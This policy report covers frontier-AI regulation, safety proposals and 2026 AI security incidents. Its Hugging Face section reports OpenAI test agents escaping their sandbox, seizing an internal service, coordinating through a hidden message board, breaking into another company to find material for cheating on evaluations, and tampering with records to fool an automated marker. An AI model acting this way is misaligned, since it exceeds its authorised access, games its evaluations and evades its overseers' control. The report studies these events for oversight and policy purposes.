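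Developers have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for older models. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay a different part of the Act, the rules on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027.

| Law | Who has the main safety duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
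|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act | Much the same developers | New York's attorney general, with a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force for new models |

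The American fines are tiny for the companies concerned. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in September, so a $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of revenue. The maximum European fine for a company with that revenue would be almost $2 billion, and the Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

But the EU's law is weaker on internal use. It excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, so a model that a company never offers in Europe could fall outside it. A developer that does sell a model there must consider dangers from the model's development as well as its use.

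The state laws depend mainly on disclosure. Employees, journalists and prosecutors can compare a developer's conduct with its published framework, and a developer that ignores its framework breaks the law. But a developer can comply with the law by publishing and following a weak framework. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that federal law go further by requiring reviews by independent evaluators and regular reports on a developer's overall risk.

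### Attempts to override state law

Congress can override state laws (preemption), but the president can't do it alone. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) traces a year of attempts. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 set up a Justice Department task force solely to fight state AI laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

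Some states backed down anyway. Colorado replaced its act in May with one based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a law much like SB 53. The White House told the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

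In June two members of the House, one from each party, published a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes the arguments at a December event. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said conflicting rules burden small companies most. He cited online-safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. Fiefia wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks and leave matters such as fraud and children's safety to the states. He also thought three years was far too long for such a fast-moving technology.

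The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which include the main subjects of the California and New York laws. In return, it would give the federal government a power that no state has claimed. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On paper, this would close the biggest gap in the older powers, but it would be hard to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, particularly if the evidence was inside the company. A Senate draft from September would also let the federal government block unsafe models, override state laws and add a duty of care for AI companies, according to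 Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The November elections changed the prospects for these bills. Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to it. They report Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so a bill that Trump opposed would need around 30 Republican representatives and at least 11 Republican senators.

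### The White House Accord

Without a federal statute, the main national commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promises controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure problems are fixed. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord as saying that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

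The Accord is entirely voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit points out that the Accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

Ruberry (2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC lead the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. The group met the companies on 3 December and agreed the first dates, which appear in Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

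| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Assign some of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that the company is keeping to the Accord |

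The deadlines are for setting up an inspection system, but auditors have no deadline for finishing an inspection. The controls should at least address the right danger, since CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that they are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". But a company could meet every deadline with lenient standards and a friendly auditor.

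The Accord may still have some legal force. If a company falsely advertised that it was complying, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps run the task force, so he would be well placed to know whether the claim was true. It is less clear whether he would sue a company that had signed an agreement with the president he serves under.

### Amodei's plan to pace development

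Anthropic's chief executive wants much more than the Accord contains. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly building its successors, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

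He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains models as well as test finished ones.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
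3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The first step would fix a weakness in most AI audits, which is that an auditor who sees only a finished model has to trust the company's account of how it made and used the model. Someone who works in the building can read internal messages and notice when staff skip a test. Amodei compares this with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, however, an auditor who is there only with the company's permission has no legal powers. Anthropic committed to the step alone, and six METR researchers have had such access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

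In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside every frontier developer, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The law would also limit the speed of self-improvement, possibly by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.

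Suppose a company finishes a model every 180 days. If such a wait stopped all research for 90 days after each one, the cycle would take 270 days and the pace would fall by a third. METR estimated that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before October 2025, so with the wait it would still move at about 1.3 times its earlier pace (2 × 180 ÷ 270). The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

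Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would slow it by at most 7% on the same assumptions. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, until January 2027, to improve its security.

Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI made a similar criticism, telling reporters that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him alongside Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban. The criticism is fair if the aim is to return to the pace of 2025. A wait could still help if evaluators used it to find a dangerous flaw before the model had shaped its successor, and if someone then had the authority to extend the wait.

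### Licences and limits on computing power

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, would forbid some systems. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program strong in only one of these, such as a chess engine, would face few restrictions. A developer whose system was strong in two would have to register it before training, and would need outside audits and official approval before releasing it. A developer whose system was strong in all three would need approval before training, and would have to show that the risk of major harm was below a set level.

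On top of these licences, he proposes two limits on computing power. No company could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, until countries agreed to raise the limits. The second limit is roughly the combined peak speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that speed, a training run would reach the first limit in about 116 days, but in practice it would take two or three times as long because chips seldom run at full speed.

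Regulators like limits based on computing power because they can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. Training at this scale takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. But better algorithms do more with the same computing power. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, a model trained at the limit in two years would be as capable as one trained today with eight times as much. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to keep models of the same ability out of reach.

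Aguirre would keep Tool AI, his term for systems that people can control. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, argues that researchers with such tools could achieve most of what AGI promises. It concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, which it calls "a real cost". The delay is hard to estimate, because nobody knows how much faster an autonomous AI would find a cure, or how soon a clinical trial could confirm it. The chapter also proposes a large public programme to prove mathematically that AI systems have certain properties, such as a working off-switch. Engineers can prove such properties for short programs, but not yet for a frontier model.

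### Pauses and treaties

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a pause, all of which begin when tests show that a model has dangerous abilities. In the first and weakest, public pressure persuades a developer to pause. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause together. In the third, they let one auditor test all their models and pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The second and third versions are agreements between companies, so they carry the same antitrust risk as an agreed slowdown.

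Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar have proposed the strictest version in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would forbid releasing superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency could protect the public. The economic harm would be large and certain, since American companies would lose revenue and their customers would wait longer for better models. The benefit would depend partly on what foreign developers did during the pause.

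The AI Futures Project offers a plan for dealing with that problem in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which countries agree to slow the most advanced development together. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of ability is developed in a given country or worldwide. In the scenario, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks it may be better to start with domestic regulation. A domestic law would give American regulators practice in measuring AI abilities and inspecting companies, and it would make an American promise to slow down more credible to other countries.

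No country would keep to such an agreement for long unless it could check that others were doing the same. Inspectors could start by comparing manufacturers' sales records with the chips in declared data centres. They could also look for undeclared data centres by their power use and cooling equipment, which satellites can often see. Finding out what the chips were doing would be harder, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Monitoring devices or random inspections of computing records could help distinguish these uses, but governments would have to trust that inspectors weren't stealing commercial or military secrets.

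Much of this technology needs more work. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity for an internationally coordinated slowdown. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, responded with recommendations that include using existing talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. As a modest start, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

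### Who would control the controllers?

The companies that call for regulation may end up writing it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI liked Amodei's November essay but judged Anthropic by its lobbying. He said the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei says he will now make his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposed testing this by putting the principles in a strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

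Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry that companies could capture their regulator even if the law is well written. Regulators can't reliably tell whether a model will be dangerous, so approving models one at a time could give reckless companies "a stamp of approval". Fixed rules, such as a limit on computing power, give a company less room to sway its regulator, but they also make mistakes harder to correct. An approval system would be safer if government chose the auditors, funded them through a levy on developers, and had them publish their reasons for each decision. Exempting companies below $500 million in revenue, as California largely does, weakens the complaint that the rules protect big companies from small ones.

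Licensing could concentrate power in government too. The June order against Anthropic came three months after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute about military uses of its models. There is no proof that the two were connected, but an administration with the power to stop any model could use that power against a company it disliked. Requiring the government to give written reasons and letting companies appeal quickly to a court would reduce the danger.

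Aguirre argues that uncontrolled AGI would worsen the concentration of power, because whoever owned the AI could replace large numbers of people. He suggests having public and nonprofit developers, and public ownership of shares in large AI companies. Releasing models openly would spread power more widely, but it would also let anyone remove the safeguards.

### Enforcement and competition with China

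Export controls on chips show how hard it would be to enforce a limit on computing power. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had been shipped, according to licensing records released in November. If each chip were about as fast as an H100, their combined speed would be almost nine times Aguirre's limit for a single system. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centres until November, when Commerce issued an interim rule to address this loophole.

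Policy was partly to blame for these failures, since officials approved the sales and were slow to act on renting. Some smuggling would continue under any policy, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips working together, which is much harder to hide than a few crates. As algorithms improved, smaller clusters would become dangerous and enforcement would become less reliable, so computing limits would work best as a way to gain a few years.

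Many opponents of a slowdown think China would use it to catch up. Trump said at the signing of the Accord that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". Anthropic shares part of this worry. In an essay about 2028, it argues that democracies must lead, and that their large advantage in computing power exists partly because of export controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that, alongside any slowdown, Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against model theft.

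How much the US can slow down alone depends on the size of its lead. If American companies are six months ahead and Chinese developers keep their pace, one 90-day wait would use half the lead, and a wait for each of two models a year would use all of it. Chinese developers might slow down too, because some of them learn from American models. So the US could pause briefly on its own without losing its lead, but a lasting pause needs either much tighter chip controls or an agreement with China. Aguirre argues that speed doesn't bring security, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, winning the race only determines which country loses control first. People who believe developers can learn to control it in time have no reason to accept that argument, and this disagreement about control matters more to the dispute than any estimate of China's progress.

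### Rules aimed at the wrong target

Each of these measures relies on a definition that could become outdated. One objection, published in Lawfare, is that many state and federal bills treat AI as static and may not cover future models. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below it, and would cover a large model that did nothing alarming. Lawmakers can reply that the threshold only determines which companies must look for risks, and that they can revise it. California's technology department must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027.

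Definitions based on ability have a different problem, which is that they can cover too much or apply too late. The Sanders-Casar bill's criteria for superintelligence include accelerating AI research, breaking into secured computer systems, and resisting shutdown. METR's findings suggest that Claude already accelerates AI research, and OpenAI's agents have broken into secured systems. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the bill would ban models that companies already sell. If a system had to meet all of them, regulators might recognise superintelligence only after it had resisted shutdown.

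Many rules also apply too late. A duty to publish a safety report when a model goes on sale does little about the months when its developer was already using it. California's quarterly summaries, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and Amodei's embedded evaluators all deal with that earlier period. Of these, only the summaries are law, and they give state officials information but no power to stop anything.

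## How have institutions coped with AI-related security incidents?

Institutions got through the main AI-related security incidents of 2026 without a catastrophe. Once companies and agencies knew what was wrong, they usually repaired the damage or warned others within days. They were much slower to notice problems, and governments often knew only what a company chose to tell them. Four cases from the second half of the year tested whether institutions could contain a developer's own AI agents, repair software behind most websites, keep up with criminals who use AI, and judge a discovery that might have undermined new encryption standards.

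### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them cheat. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes signs of trouble going back to May.

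| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the tests, but staff let them continue |
| 5 July | After an internal service crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
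| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack was probably on 27 June, two weeks before it began. On-call staff traced the alert to the hacking tests and knew that agents were passing messages through an internal service, but advised that there was no need to stop. Incident-response leaders still did not grasp the significance of the messages in early July. It also seems to have been unclear who should decide, since OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause or end a test.

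Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, and that AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally take days. The company first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an open model on its own computers, which many hospitals or town councils could not have done.

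The company also reported the attack to law enforcement. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after others had contained the threat and notified the FBI. The agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems triggered the 19 July alert, which would not have sounded if they had stopped after Hugging Face.

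The known harm was limited. The agents took credentials and some internal data and copied four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents also used four accounts on other services during the attack.

Some critics objected to OpenAI's description of agents acting on their own. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), pointed out that people had decided to switch off the safeguards. But nobody had told the agents to attack another company, so the incident was a failure to control the models as well as a failure of ordinary security management.

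#### Who investigated

OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined to help the group cheat.

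The investigators took no payment, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' reasoning and actions. But their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions, none of which covered how well the company's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their findings, though they reported that it removed nothing important beyond what they noted. They couldn't question the model that did most of the hacking. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

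Governments initially had less information about the attack. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) doubted that state laws obliged OpenAI to report it and listed questions that officials couldn't yet answer, such as how long OpenAI had taken to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI later volunteered answers to both. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers and enough expert staff to use what they learn.

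State attorneys general can demand evidence, but their work is slow. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 of them ordered OpenAI in early August to keep everything related to the attack. Alabama opened an investigation later that month. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California sued on 16 November, four months after the attack, and that its attorney general called the attack one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that every major laboratory had found the same kind of problem and that it had been open about its own.

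### The emergency repair of PHP

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In August, researchers at the security company Calif found two serious flaws in it. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that they used an AI model, though a person decided where to look. An attacker could use the flaws to crash a website, read its memory or, in some cases, take over the server.

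The maintainers received the first report on 1 August, and a second team independently found the same flaws that month, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The details leaked on 20 October, about two days before the planned fix, so the maintainers released it on 21 October, 81 days after the first report and about a day after the leak. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, had known about one of the flaws since 2024 but had stalled for months over how to fix it.

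The PHP Foundation's only full-time employee was its director, Elizabeth Barron, who worked with 14 mostly part-time contractors. She told Reuters that proposed changes to the code had nearly doubled in a year while the number of contributors had not (*PHP Foundation 'under-funded' with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*, The Straits Times). AI has made flaws easier to find, but a person still has to check each one. A week before the emergency, Daubois (2026) explained in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a member of the team reads each report and tries to reproduce the fault before giving a verdict.

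The maintainers could publish a patch but couldn't install it on anyone's server. Two US security agencies issued alerts the same day, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised owners who couldn't install the patch to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took theirs offline. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its guidance.

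Large hosting companies could protect their customers. OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes how the French company protected more than six million websites, including those on eight old versions of PHP for which it had to write its own patches. Smaller website owners often had nobody to do this. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* reports that nearly 73% of PHP installations used versions long past the end of official support. Two days after the fix, 34.4 million installations were still vulnerable, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*.

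About three weeks after the fix, security companies had seen millions of attempted attacks but confirmed only a handful of break-ins. Some experts told ITPro that the threat had been overblown because the flaws were hard to exploit on a working website. That difficulty may have protected the 34.4 million installations more than the speed of the fix did.

The count of break-ins may also be too low. Amazon detected attempts on 17 October, four days before the fix, and doesn't know whether any succeeded (Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026)). Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes an attacker who entered a network affiliated with the US government and tried passwords on every user account. Thieves often use stolen passwords weeks later, when nobody connects their use to the theft.

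### The autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks

Agencies could not stop criminals' growing use of AI by fixing a single fault. On 24 November the NCSC announced that attacks involving AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency saw attackers using familiar methods more quickly and at lower cost, and judged that basic precautions would block almost all of these methods. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

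Both agencies gave these warnings about two months or more after the activity began. Japan had earlier figures because companies there have had to report such breaches to the privacy regulator since 2022. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, nearly eight times the spring rate of fewer than 200 a month. The PHP flaws can't explain the rise, since the earliest known attempt to use them came on 17 October. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures don't show how many, or how much harm followed.

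These agencies can warn, advise and investigate, but they can't make every business secure. The NCSC's judgement is reassuring only for organisations that follow its advice, and the use of unsupported versions of PHP shows that many don't. Nobody has published a reliable total for the damage.

### Reviewing a threat to encryption

On 30 November Anthropic published results that one of its internal Claude models had found on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. One result was a new quantum attack on some versions of the mathematical problem these methods rely on. If it had broken the US standards based on lattices, governments and banks would have had to rethink a costly change of encryption they had already begun.

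Experts answered the main question very quickly. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack did not break the standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue the change. The assessment is dated November, which suggests that the panel saw the results before publication. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, announced that it remained confident in its standards, and the attack caused no known harm.

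This is the best performance of the four, but also the easiest test. Computers had already checked the proofs, so the experts only had to work out what the proofs meant for real systems. The discoverer had also published its work and wanted it reviewed. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that US officials urged organisations that same week to replace older encryption faster because of separate, unpublished discoveries. The officials saw no immediate, widespread threat, but outside experts can't check that judgement as they checked the lattice results.

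### Adaptation or goodwill?

On a favourable reading of these cases, institutions learned from small failures before a large one occurred. OpenAI shut down the model behind the attack and extended its monitoring to training and tests. It also asked California to require developers to monitor models for such breaches during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the attack might not lead to regulation by itself, but that US regulators had now had several "wake-up moments".

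A less favourable reading is that the shocks were small and the public depended on companies' cooperation. OpenAI chose to admit responsibility, and Anthropic chose to publish its attack on lattices instead of selling or hiding it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that by late July only those two developers had disclosed that models had escaped their controls. Other developers may have had no escapes, or may not have disclosed them. In September three state legislators who had written AI safety laws asked the companies to negotiate a safety pact themselves, because AI was likely to advance faster than government could act (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).

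Both readings fit the record, but the dependence on goodwill is more worrying for the future. A company is most willing to disclose an incident that did little damage, and would have much stronger reasons to stay silent about one that could bankrupt it or send its executives to prison.

### What moderate incidents can show about larger ones

A run of incidents without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. If each incident had a 1% chance of becoming catastrophic, 80 incidents, the number California gives for OpenAI, would still have about a 45% chance (0.99⁸⁰) of passing without a catastrophe. The next 80 would then have about a 55% chance of including at least one. The true risk per incident may be far below 1%, but 80 safe outcomes aren't enough to establish that, and future incidents will involve more capable models.

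Harm can also grow much faster than the number of incidents. A team that can examine 50 reports a week can keep up with 45. With 100 a week, its backlog grows by 50 weekly, and the dangerous reports may be among those it hasn't examined. Outside help also becomes scarce. Hugging Face could call on forensic specialists and cooperate with OpenAI, but if thousands of companies were attacked in the same week, they would compete for the same specialists.

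The July attack was also easier to survive because of the agents' goals. Wijk and colleagues found that agents who tampered with their records were trying to fool an automated marker rather than people. The attack lost momentum partly because many agents' test runs ended and partly because the group had found little that helped it cheat. Defenders couldn't count on either advantage against agents with a lasting goal and a reason to hide from humans.

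Comparing the speed of attackers and defenders would be more informative than counting disasters. OpenAI's agents took control of parts of several systems less than 13 hours after first running commands on Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI's alert came about eight days after the start, roughly 15 times as long. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find something worrying. It believes its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

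Drills could test that belief. Outsiders could place a harmless but rule-breaking AI agent in a developer's research systems without warning the staff, then time how long the staff take to stop it. Repeating the drill with each new generation of models would show whether the staff were keeping up, and running several drills at once would show when they became overloaded.

Better records would also help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, which had documented 44 earlier cases of agents defying their users, wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst. The logs could show in what share of incidents a developer caught its own agents before they reached anyone else. If that share rose as models became more capable, it would be evidence that institutions were adapting.

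## Does concern about extinction draw attention from present harms?

Concern about extinction probably doesn't make ordinary people worry less about present harms. Whether it takes lawmakers' time or funders' money away from those harms is less clear, because the evidence is thin and mixed. Money and experts devoted to trying to catch the next escaped agent could instead go to investigating products that hurt people now.

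### The charge

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written that paper, replied within days through the DAIR Institute (2023).

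They called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". In their view, the letter ignored harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking data, synthetic media was spreading prejudice and falsehood, and a few people were gaining too much power. They added that talk of "powerful digital minds" hides the responsibility of the people who build AI. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, then at Hugging Face, as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

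The two groups agreed on more than their tone suggests. The letter also asked for watermarks on synthetic media, audits, and liability for harm caused by AI. It opposed leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders" (reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023), and the four critics agreed. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products produce.

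Mueller similarly complains that fear of AGI encourages damaging laws. But he would mostly rely on existing laws, while Gebru and her co-authors want new duties for companies. So people who consider concern about extinction a distraction can still disagree about how much regulation AI needs.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds little support for most of them. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the letter, so a critic might want an independent assessment. The argument contains three claims that need different evidence: that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms, that it diverts money and lawmaking from them, and that it benefits AI companies.

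### What alarming headlines do to readers

The best evidence about public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none.

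Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If concern about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who had read about extinction should have rated those harms lower.

| Rating | Study | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
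| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few striking results will appear by chance. The adjusted P values account for this, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. By that standard, the headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but none of them significantly reduced concern about immediate harms. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

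The strongest sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Study 3, which had more participants, did not replicate it. Its unadjusted P value implies that the true effect in that study was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A small distracting effect is therefore still possible, and the article's title is stronger than its data justify. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, where she said the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim is untrue.

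The experiments also let participants give every danger a high rating, whereas a legislator with time for one bill has to choose among them. Participants saw only five headlines, far less than months of news coverage. An editor who runs a story about extinction may also drop one about biased hiring software, so readers never see it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments directly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk that March, but it measured how the talk changed opinions about existential risk. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

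### Laws and money

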